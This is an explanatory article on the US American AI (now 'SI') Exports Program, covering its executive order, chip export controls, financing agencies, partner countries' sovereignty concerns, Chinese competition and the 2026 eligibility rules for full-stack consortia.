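# The American AI Exports Program: full-stack AI packages for partner countries

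## The executive order of July 2025 and its aims

The American AI Exports Program is a US Commerce Department scheme for selling American artificial intelligence abroad in complete packages, from chips to finished applications. President Donald Trump created it on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. Companies form a consortium and propose a package, and Commerce decides which packages US officials will promote to foreign governments and firms. Commerce named the first 33 on 16 November 2026, and a second route, for single deals, opened on 30 November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The program is now officially called the American SI Exports Program, because since autumn 2026 the US government has used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI" to refer to the same technology.

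### Chip licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

Selling AI abroad means selling chips, and exporting the most powerful ones often requires government permission. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the Commerce Department does most of this work. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that the department keeps a list of controlled goods and can require a licence to export them.

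The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export licences, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed loopholes in those rules, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as covering chips "critical for military advantage". Training and running the largest AI models takes huge numbers of these chips, so the rules also limit what Chinese developers can build. But if the rules cover only China, a buyer in a third country can import the chips and ship them on to China, a practice known as diversion.

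In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to close that gap with a single worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 other countries faced caps on chip imports, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It was also meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

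The rule lasted four months. Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed it. A number of US allies also opposed it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

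Commerce promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, but progress was slow. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still on the books but unenforced, and concluded that Commerce should have formally reported its non-enforcement policy to Congress. A new regulation finally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The export program therefore took shape during a year and a half in which nobody outside government knew what the permanent licensing rules would be.

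In May 2025 the administration also took a different approach to chip exports, making deals with individual governments. It agreed to export chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, read the July order as an attempt to generalize from those two deals. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* points out that the Gulf states needed a deal because the United States required a licence for the chips they wanted. It is much less clear what a government program adds where companies can export without a licence. Deals with individual governments have continued alongside the program. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

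### What the order requires

Section 1 of Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), states that the United States must lead in AI development and also ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Section 2 adds a defensive goal, to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", whom the order does not name.

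Section 3 of the order gave Commerce 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to establish the program in consultation with the State Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Commerce launched it that October with plans for a dedicated export team and a website, AIexports.gov, to connect sellers with "trusted foreign buyers", according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Commerce then had to issue a public call for proposals, with at most 90 days for companies to respond, but the order set no separate date for the call. Commerce opened it on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

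Every proposal has to offer a "full-stack" package, meaning one that covers five layers:

1. Hardware and cloud: chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, with a description of how much of the equipment comes from American factories.
2. Data pipelines and labeling systems, the tools that move, prepare and tag the data an AI system uses.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Measures to keep those models and systems secure, including against cyberattack.
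5. Applications for specific uses, such as healthcare, education, agriculture, transportation or software engineering.

The consortium must also name its target countries or regional blocs, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. The proposal must comply with US export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies. A place in the program does not replace an export licence, so someone must still apply for one if the chips in a package require it.

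The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of OSTP. The selected proposals become "priority AI export packages", which get earlier access to the government support that Section 4 describes.

### The money and the agencies behind it

Commerce picks the packages, and the State Department coordinates support for them through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG). President Biden set up this committee of federal agencies in June 2024, and the Secretary of State chairs it. Section 4 requires the Secretary, working with the group, to write a single government strategy for promoting American AI abroad and to line up technical, financial and diplomatic resources to support the chosen packages. State must also help partner countries create "pro-innovation" conditions for American systems, and must analyze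 regulations in those countries that make American products less competitive.

The order lists the financing tools by their place in the US legal code, without naming the agencies that hold them. Those agencies are the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which finances purchases of American exports; the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in projects abroad; and the Trade and Development Agency (USTDA), which pays for early planning.

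| Tool | Agency | What it does for a foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loan | EXIM | Lends the buyer money for American goods and services, which the buyer repays over time |
| Loan guarantee | EXIM | Covers a private lender if the buyer defaults, so the lender can offer a lower rate or a longer term |
| Equity investment | DFC | Buys a share in a project, such as a data center company, so the project needs less debt |
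| Co-financing | DFC | Puts money in beside other lenders and investors to fill a gap |
| Political risk insurance | DFC | Compensates investors for losses from events such as expropriation or political violence, which makes them readier to fund projects in risky countries |
| Credit guarantee | DFC | Takes on part of a lender's risk in a project |
| Technical assistance and feasibility studies | USTDA | Pays for expert work before a purchase, for instance on whether a site has enough power |

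The order provides no new money. It directs agencies to use their existing tools as far as the law permits, and Section 5 makes the whole order subject to the funds Congress provides. That section also rules out any legal right to support, so a consortium that gets no loan cannot sue for one.

In its first analysis of the order, IAPS found that EXIM could have $135 billion in loans outstanding and had used only $34.1 billion, which left room for about $100 billion more. DFC had a ceiling of $60 billion, with $11 billion still available. IAPS concluded that even if both agencies had spent everything on AI, they would not have added much to the financing that American companies can already raise. The agencies' tools are close to irrelevant for a buyer on the scale of Qatar, but they look more useful in poorer countries, where a guarantee or an insurance policy might persuade a hesitant lender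 to join a project.

### The theory: sell the stack, set the standard

The order does not spell out why the packages should contain all five layers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a policy roadmap released the same day, gives a fuller argument at the start of its third part, on diplomacy and security. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the United States must export every layer of its AI technology, along with the standards behind it, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan warns that failing to meet these countries' demand "would be an unforced error" because they would turn to America's rivals. It argues that spreading American technology will stop the rivals "from making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology".

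Economists call this mechanism lock-in. Suppose a health ministry buys an American package. Its records go into an American cloud, its programmers write software around an American model, and its staff learn to use the tools. Its security checks and purchasing rules come to follow the specifications those products already meet. If the ministry later prefers another supplier, it has to move the data, rewrite the software, retrain the staff and revise the rules. The first purchase therefore strongly influences the second. Once enough ministries and companies in a region have made the same choice, newcomers have a reason to follow, because they want systems that work with everyone else's.

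Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States* described the goal more bluntly than the government did, as making partners dependent on American technology. It compared this goal with the long-standing argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that American AI should become the world's standard.

Lock-in may not work equally well at every layer. IAPS notes that full-stack packages encourage countries that buy American hardware to run American models on it too, when they might otherwise turn to China for the models and applications. That is an advantage only if countries can run Chinese software on American chips, in which case selling chips alone may not spread American standards.

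The order has three aims. The first is to increase sales for American companies. The second is security, which means keeping partners off Chinese technology and American chips out of Chinese hands. The third is to have other countries adopt American technical standards and ways of governing AI. A single package can serve all three. IAPS argues that if American hardware runs only American models for applications agreed in advance, there is far less risk that someone will divert or misuse the chips.

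These aims often conflict, however. More sales mean more data centers abroad from which chips could be diverted. The Action Plan calls for exports to every willing country, but also for location checks on chips and closer monitoring of the people who use them. In November 2026, the same month that Commerce named the first packages, it imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the government both to global adoption of American technology and to preventing its misuse, without indicating which takes priority when the two conflict.

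Commercial and standard-setting aims can also conflict. Companies make the most money in rich markets, and they will sell a single layer to a customer who wants only one. Spreading standards requires a presence in poorer countries too, where sales may barely justify the effort. Partner governments that worry about depending on China may also worry about depending on the United States, especially if American diplomats regard their privacy laws as trade barriers.

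### The first analyses

The most detailed early assessment came from IAPS, which found that the full-stack idea addresses a real problem. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had said at a think-tank event that foreign governments, particularly in the Global South, struggle to navigate American companies' many separate products, while Chinese suppliers sell simple turnkey packages. IAPS suspected that the program was also meant to reach markets that American companies might otherwise neglect because they matter more to US foreign policy than to company revenue. Diplomats could also help with obstacles that a single company may find hard to overcome, such as data privacy rules and limits on foreign investment.

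IAPS expected faster export licences to be among the program's most valuable benefits, even though the order hardly mentions export controls. This would make the program most attractive in countries where chips need a licence. IAPS also thought it might grow into an industry-friendly successor to the part of the Diffusion Rule that gave trusted data center operators easier access to chips. The guess about licences proved correct, as Stan lists faster export control reviews among the benefits for the packages Commerce chose in 2026.

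IAPS was more doubtful about the requirement to name applications in advance. Companies do not usually build a data center for a fixed list of uses, because the same chips and models can serve many purposes and the technology changes quickly. The order left it unclear whether a consortium could put spare capacity to other uses. It also set no security standard for packages, no minimum share of American manufacturing and no rules on who should own the infrastructure, and it said little about how a consortium should be organized. Commerce had to settle all of this later in its eligibility rules. IAPS also saw a contradiction in the administration's talk of allies building on American technology, because a package that already runs from chips to applications leaves them little to build.

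Other think tanks focused on diplomacy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described a shift from restricting American AI to promoting it, with the Gulf deals as an early example. It warned that promotion would need sustained diplomatic and commercial effort after the backlash against the Diffusion Rule. An Atlantic Council commentary called the export packages "novel and ambitious" but described the Action Plan's approach to international partnerships as "all sticks, few carrots".

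Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) went further, objecting that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply with the full technology stack, and that the export packages would tie partners into "dependent tech ecosystems". The complaint about missing incentives is a little unfair to the order, whose loans, guarantees and studies could make a purchase noticeably cheaper or safer for a buyer. But the text supports the larger criticism, because American companies write the proposals and pick the target countries, American officials choose the winners, and the order gives foreign governments no part in either step.

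## The offer to partner countries, October 2025 to March 2026

The Commerce Department launched the program on 21 October 2025, the last day the order allowed, with most of the rules still undecided. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the department wanted to hear from American and foreign technology companies before settling the program's structure.

The request for information, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) a week later, contained 28 questions. Some were very basic, such as whether a consortium needed a minimum number of members, whether one company should lead it, and under what conditions a foreign company could join. Commerce also asked whether it should choose many consortia or only a few, and whether American companies outside any consortium should get help too. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) extended the deadline from 28 November to 13 December. The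 public docket lists 238 comments.

### What respondents wanted

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China and Iran, wanted the program to put close allies first. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) names Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea among them, and argues that companies in such countries can contribute in return. Ukrainian firms, for example, make battle-proven AI systems, and the US Army is already learning from them.

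FDD also wanted strict checks on exporters. A company would have to disclose its ownership if a foreign adversary controlled at least 10 percent of it, or 5 percent in sensitive sectors such as health care and defense, and Commerce might bar it from the program. FDD argued that Chinese law compels Chinese firms abroad to cooperate on state security, and that Beijing can also influence companies through "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. However, one apparent purpose of the program was to make American technology easier to buy in the Global South, and FDD's choice of countries fits poorly with it. Japan and South Korea are much less likely to need that help.

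The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, asked Commerce in *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) to make clear that the program exists to expand American exports, not to act as a gatekeeper. If foreign buyers treated Commerce's list as a seal of approval, American companies outside it could lose sales. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, saw a similar risk in countries like India, where American cloud companies already sell AI services from local data centers. A government channel there might only slow deals down and politicize them.

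The Center also wanted Commerce to include allies as partners to extend the reach of American exports, and to concentrate its resources on priority regions. It advised the department to stress economic and security benefits instead of values. Other respondents appealed to democratic values, judging by the title of Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025).

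SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, wanted the definition of the AI stack broadened to include chipmaking technology, older types of chip, and energy and environmental control systems. AI data centers depend on all of these, though the change would presumably also let more of SEMI's members seek federal support. SEMI asked Commerce to admit foreign companies that pass a vetting process, arguing that the AI industry is global and that their participation would strengthen allied supply chains. It also asked for faster export licenses.

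Anthropic and OpenAI wanted help with foreign copyright laws. Anthropic complained that restrictive rules create uncertainty for American exporters and give their competitors an advantage, and OpenAI asked for closer alignment on copyright. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, suggested that American cloud providers should lead the consortia.

Several companies also raised concerns that, in Chavez's view, probably came from their foreign customers. Buyers wanted control over their data, computing power and models, and over how they deploy them. They wanted to know when the US government could access their data, and what would happen if Washington disrupted the service. Some companies were already marketing sovereignty. consensusdrift noted in *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* that OpenAI's response included a package for "sovereign compute and secure cloud".

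### Kratsios's offer in New Delhi

The administration made its fullest case on sovereignty on 20 February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios (2026) argued that the AI stack is too complex for any country to build entirely by itself, but that a country can still be sovereign if it owns the best available technology and uses it to benefit its own people. He said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours." In his account, a country can keep sensitive data within its borders and adapt American open models to its own languages while its companies develop their own products. He argued that countries that hold out for self-sufficiency will fall behind.

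He also announced several initiatives to support the offer. One of these, the National Champions Initiative, would let a partner country's leading AI companies supply part of an American package, so that no country would have to choose between buying the stack and developing its own industry. Commerce later wrote a legal test for which companies qualify.

A new branch of the Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad, would help get the systems running. MeriTalk reported that this Tech Corps would send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. They might help teachers plan lessons with AI or a regional health office analyze its data. Service was due to begin in autumn 2026, after the program's first sales. This schedule was optimistic, since Commerce did not name the first packages until mid-November.

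The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to afford the technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists new financing programs at EXIM, DFC, the State Department and the Small Business Administration. The day before, the State Department had announced a $200 million program to fund smartphones with AI across the Indo-Pacific.

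The last initiative concerned AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, would help companies develop standards that let different agents work together securely. These standards could spread American technical norms even to countries that never buy a full package.

Kratsios also attacked international regulation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that AI policy must be local and that centralized control would hold back adoption. This fits his view of sovereignty, because both leave decisions to national governments. It also suits the United States, since a country that negotiates alone has less leverage over American suppliers than a group of countries would.

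In practice the United States has been more flexible. It signed the summit's Delhi Declaration alongside 91 countries and international organizations, including China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the signing as possible openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. In September 2026 the United States and China also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

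Kratsios also promised in the speech that the United States would not impose global standards or pursue "vendor-lock-in". This is harder to reconcile with official policy, because the executive order explicitly aims to spread American standards worldwide, and selling a full stack would do so mainly through lock-in.

Alongside the export program, the United States was organizing countries that supply the AI industry. The US-led Pax Silica declaration commits its members to cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and other parts of the supply chain, largely to reduce their dependence on China. Chavez argues that Pax Silica could give members more leverage than the export program does, because they would help produce the technology as well as buy it.

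The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced the call for proposals on 16 March 2026, less than a month after the Delhi speech. Companies therefore had to start designing packages that were supposed to offer sovereignty while its meaning was, as Chavez put it, "still taking shape".

### What a buyer controls

Chavez describes the American offer as sovereignty at the point of deployment. A government decides how to set up and use its AI systems but still depends on American companies and US law for much of what those systems need.

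| Layer | What the buyer can control | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where to store it, and who holds the encryption keys | US legal orders to an American provider that holds the data |
| Applications | What they do, who uses them and under what rules | Whether the models and cloud services they rely on stay available |
| Models | An open-weight model, which it can download, run and modify itself | Access to a closed model, and the timing and content of updates |
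| Chips | How to use the chips it already owns | The supply of more and newer chips, which may need a US export licence |

Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data it controls, even if a partner country keeps that data within its borders. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider has less usable data to hand over. American companies also offer confidential computing, which CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes as a way to use AI models on sensitive data without exposing it even to the cloud provider. CNAS suggests that the program's financing could cover part of the extra cost.

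Encryption cannot help if the service stops. Chavez notes that the White House has offered partners no guarantee of uninterrupted access and no right to keep operating if US policy changes. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the country that makes them can withdraw within days, as the United States did with Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

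Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compare this dependence with the history of GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the technology and have obligations to their shareholders as well as their government. But AI is much harder to duplicate than GPS. The cost of keeping up with the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so they recommend more modest measures for most countries, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

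The administration replies that American infrastructure can be independent once it is located in the partner country, that its security keeps the risk of hidden "backdoors" low, and that going without it would cost more. CNAS adds a practical argument against storing all data domestically. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of three AWS data centers there, causing severe outages in banking and other services, and the country's data residency rules limited the use of backups abroad. This is a good reason to spread data across borders, but it does little to reassure a government whose main worry is a decision in Washington.

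Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, agree with Kratsios that most countries cannot build the full stack. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, fixes what it can and diversifies its suppliers. The advice to diversify is awkward for the program, because a package can include local companies and open models while its chips, cloud and main model all come from the United States. The US government could then cut off all three, even if the buyer gets them from different suppliers.

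### How partner countries have responded

Most governments that want sovereign AI still buy American technology while trying to depend on it less. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) tracks government-backed projects to build domestic computing power, models or datasets. Its index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

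CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three-fifths of these infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. A country that builds its own data center to avoid relying on American cloud companies will therefore often still use American chips. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, although some of these may have undisclosed partners.

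India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its government shares out subsidized computing power from several providers, runs a national data platform and funds models in Indian languages. Chavez reports that Indian officials have clearly described these programs as a way to depend less on foreign AI infrastructure. But American chips and software tools remain central to the system, so India has more control over who gets computing power than over its supply.

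European governments have been more openly suspicious. After the June 2026 cutoff, the French president warned that they could not build on models that might disappear overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework already aims to minimize dependence on technology from outside the EU. Chavez considers some European requirements legitimate and others disguised trade barriers, and thinks American officials need to tell them apart.

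Poorer countries have fewer options. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to build a shared computing center for African researchers. It expects around 100 users in the first year. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which uses Oracle's services and Nvidia's chips, has a budget of $3.54 billion. American loans and guarantees would make far more difference in Cape Town than in Abu Dhabi. But the Cape Town center is meant to provide computing capacity under local governance, which a standard package would not automatically do.

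CNAS concludes that full adoption of the American stack abroad is an unrealistic and unwise goal, because even close allies will refuse that much dependence. It wants the United States to help countries build what they choose, and to favor proposals that include credible local partners. It cites Honduras, where the California company MeetKai worked through the state telecom company and gained access to government that it would have struggled to get alone.

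### The Chinese alternative

China's offer is strongest in models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign government can download one for free, adapt it and run it on its own computers. Nobody can recall that copy, even if relations with Beijing break down. This is an advantage over closed American models, although American companies such as Meta and Google also publish open-weight models.

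The Chinese models are also good. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the test than they would for an ordinary customer.

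Many government tasks need much less capability than hacking does. CNAS gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model that performs well below the best models. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than one of Meta's models. A free model somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough for a tax office or a school system.

Chinese models were almost absent from national AI projects before 2025. By mid-2026, projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates were using Alibaba's Qwen models, and another Chinese company, 01.AI, had helped Kazakhstan build its national model. American models still lead, and 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model use Meta's Llama family.

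China has much less to offer in hardware. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe open models partly as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say has left the country roughly two years behind the United States. The shortage of chips at home also limits what Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, can supply to foreign buyers. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* points out that publishing a model shifts the cost of running it to the countries that use it. Those countries need chips, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Many countries will therefore probably run Chinese models on American chips, a combination that the full-stack program is meant to discourage.

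At the cloud and application layers, Chinese companies compete by offering affordable turnkey systems, particularly in countries that American firms find less profitable. These systems can also create lock-in. Lawfare compares this to Ethiopia's telephone network, which Chinese companies built when the country had few other options. Ethiopia needed years, and a second supplier that was also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. Open models give users more freedom than telephone equipment does, but Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. It adds that users can easily remove an open model's safety guardrails, which leaves the buyer responsible for security.

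China has presented itself as a champion of the international cooperation that Kratsios rejects. In July 2025, three days after Trump signed the export order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping has described China's approach as protection against "new historical injustices" in AI. IAPP questions how much autonomy countries would gain.

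Beijing may also share less of its technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. AsiaOne reported that models already in the public domain would stay outside the controls, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. The proposal also exempts access through websites, apps and online interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore keep using Chinese models that they cannot download, although this is the kind of access a government can cut off most easily.

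## The rules for a package, April to June 2026

In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration, Commerce's export-promotion agency, settled most of the questions from the department's autumn consultation. Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The notice covers only pre-set consortia, standing teams that offer all five layers of the stack before they have a buyer. Commerce postponed the rules for on-demand consortia, which form around a single foreign deal.

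### From consortium to decision

A consortium needs no particular legal form and can have any number of members, but the largest supplier by value in each layer must be a member. A company can join several consortia and cover several layers, so a big cloud company could in principle apply almost alone. This largely met a request from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that American companies able to supply a full stack should not have to find partners.

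Each consortium chooses an anchor member, which files the proposal and deals with the Department of Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with experience selling abroad. An American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify, so the US arm of Siemens could join a consortium but not lead one. According to its *FAQs*, the department expects members to have agreements in place before they apply and encourages the anchor to include evidence of them.

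The members then describe a package that covers all five layers, though a buyer may later take only some of them. Besides the details the executive order required, they explain how they will secure the system and which items might need an export licence. They also identify the foreign competitors in each target market and explain why their offer would advance US interests there. They do not need a named buyer, but they can attach letters of intent.

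Commerce first checks that the proposal is complete. The notice allows 14 business days for this in one place and 14 days in another. Commerce then intends to decide within 60 calendar days, though the notice sets no penalty for missing that target. On that schedule, a consortium that applied on the last day could expect an answer by about 20 September, unless officials asked for more information.

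The decision itself depends on whether the package is in the national interest. After consulting the agencies that the order named, Commerce considers four things:

- whether the proposal complies with the program's rules
- whether it could advance the goals of the executive order
- what national security risks it carries, and how the consortium would reduce them
- how well its cybersecurity matches American or comparable standards

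There is no scoring formula, and the weight of each factor can vary between proposals. There is also no limit on the number of packages, so applicants do not compete for places. A rejected consortium can revise and resubmit its proposal. The Department of Commerce says a proposal may be rejected if, for example, the consortium cannot confirm that it meets the ownership rules, or people associated with a member are under criminal investigation over export controls.

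Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* points out that the notice uses "national interest" in four contexts without defining it. The phrase applies to the choice of packages, the exceptions for foreign companies, the range of eligible markets and a statement that applicants must write. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, warns that so much discretion could allow cronyism. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a hospital system for Kenya and a data center for Japan are hard to score on the same scale. But Commerce did not commit to publishing the reasons for its decisions, so favoritism would be difficult to detect.

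### The 51 percent hardware test

Commerce presumes that a package meets the US content part of the national-interest test if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and services connected with manufacturing. An American-brand chip made in Taiwan may therefore have little US content. This is a common problem, because Taiwan makes 97 percent of AI chips, according to a figure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites.

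Here is an invented example of a consortium that offers $100 million of hardware:

| Hardware | Value | US content | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made abroad | $60 million | $20 million | 33% |
| Servers and networking | $40 million | $28 million | 70% |
| Total | $100 million | $48 million | 48% |

The package is $3 million short of the US content needed for the presumption. The consortium could replace $3 million of foreign parts with American ones, or add about $16 million of the same servers and networking equipment. That equipment has higher US content, so adding it would raise the package's average to 51 percent without changing the chips.

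If the consortium changes nothing, Commerce may ask for adjustments but can still approve the package, because missing the presumption does not automatically disqualify a proposal. Meeting it does not guarantee approval either. However, another part of the notice describes the hardware test as a requirement, with exceptions tied to the scheme for foreign champions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reads the test this stricter way, so a consortium at 48 percent would be taking a risk.

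### Countries of concern

The notice bars a company from being a member, subcontractor or local partner if it is based in a "country of concern", or if such a country or its nationals hold a controlling stake in it. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists these countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

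A consortium can still include a Chinese company's products in the hardware layer if it discloses them. This is probably a practical concession because, as Pillsbury notes, Chinese companies have a large share of the global hardware supply chain. But the notice does not explain how a permitted supplier of parts differs from a forbidden subcontractor.

Companies from other foreign countries face few restrictions on data tools, security and applications. The German software company SAP could be the main supplier of applications in a package for any market. SAP is one of several European firms that GPPi says showed interest in the program.

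### Which models qualify

The company that owns a model must meet two conditions. First, no country of concern, or company or national of one, may own or control it. Second, Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of it. An open-weight model whose owner fails the second condition can still qualify if an American company that meets both conditions deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports the model as part of the package. Commerce will not accept open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if an American company does this work.

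Three examples show how this works, assuming that the French and Canadian developers have no owners from countries of concern:

| Model | Where a package can offer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| French open-weight model | Any eligible market | A qualifying American company can deploy and support it |
| Canadian closed model | Canada only, by exception | Its owner is not 51 percent American, and the open-weight option does not apply |
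| Chinese open-weight model | Nowhere | The ban on its developer overrides the open-weight option |

The Canadian developer would have to become a National Champion Enterprise, a status that grew out of Kratsios's announcement in New Delhi. The status is for foreign companies that supply the models, or the largest share of the hardware, in a package for their home country. Commerce grants it only in exceptional cases, and the consortium has to explain how including the company would advance the US national interest.

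GPPi suggests that the French company Mistral could become a champion in a package for France. But if Mistral's model is open-weight, an American partner could include it in packages for other countries without Mistral needing this status. A foreign developer can therefore reach more of the program's markets by releasing its weights, although its American partner might collect much of the revenue.

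Consensus Drift welcomes the champions scheme as a way to involve partner countries, but questions the rule that limits champions to packages for their home country. The Emirati company G42 could be a champion in packages for the United Arab Emirates but not for Egypt or India. The limit stops a foreign company from using American diplomacy to expand across a region, but it would also exclude arrangements such as Microsoft and G42's joint plans for Africa and Central Asia.

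### What designation gives, and what it asks of buyers

Designation puts a package on a public menu that US officials promote abroad. The package then receives at least one of four benefits, when officials consider this to be in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign governments and support in pursuing specific deals
- promotion at program events
- priority consideration when members apply for export licences
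- priority referrals to federal financing agencies

Simpson Thacher considers the benefits especially attractive because the Commerce Department has reportedly had large licensing backlogs and lost many staff. But Commerce explicitly says it does not guarantee a licence, financing, any particular form of advocacy or a sale. It can also support rival consortia and companies outside the program. Applicants pay their own costs and remain subject to antitrust law.

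The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* web page promises "priority access to federal financing", but the notice offers only a referral. Pillsbury reported that EXIM launched an ExportAI initiative on 21 May 2026 to support designated packages, but the bank still applies its own tests. According to EXIM's *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria*, it can finance certain strategic exports with less than 51 percent US content only if the exporter has a plan to expand its American workforce within three to five years and the deal meets at least one of seven criteria, such as gaining a foothold in a market that foreign competitors dominate. So a consortium like the one in the example could be designated and still not get a loan for its buyer.

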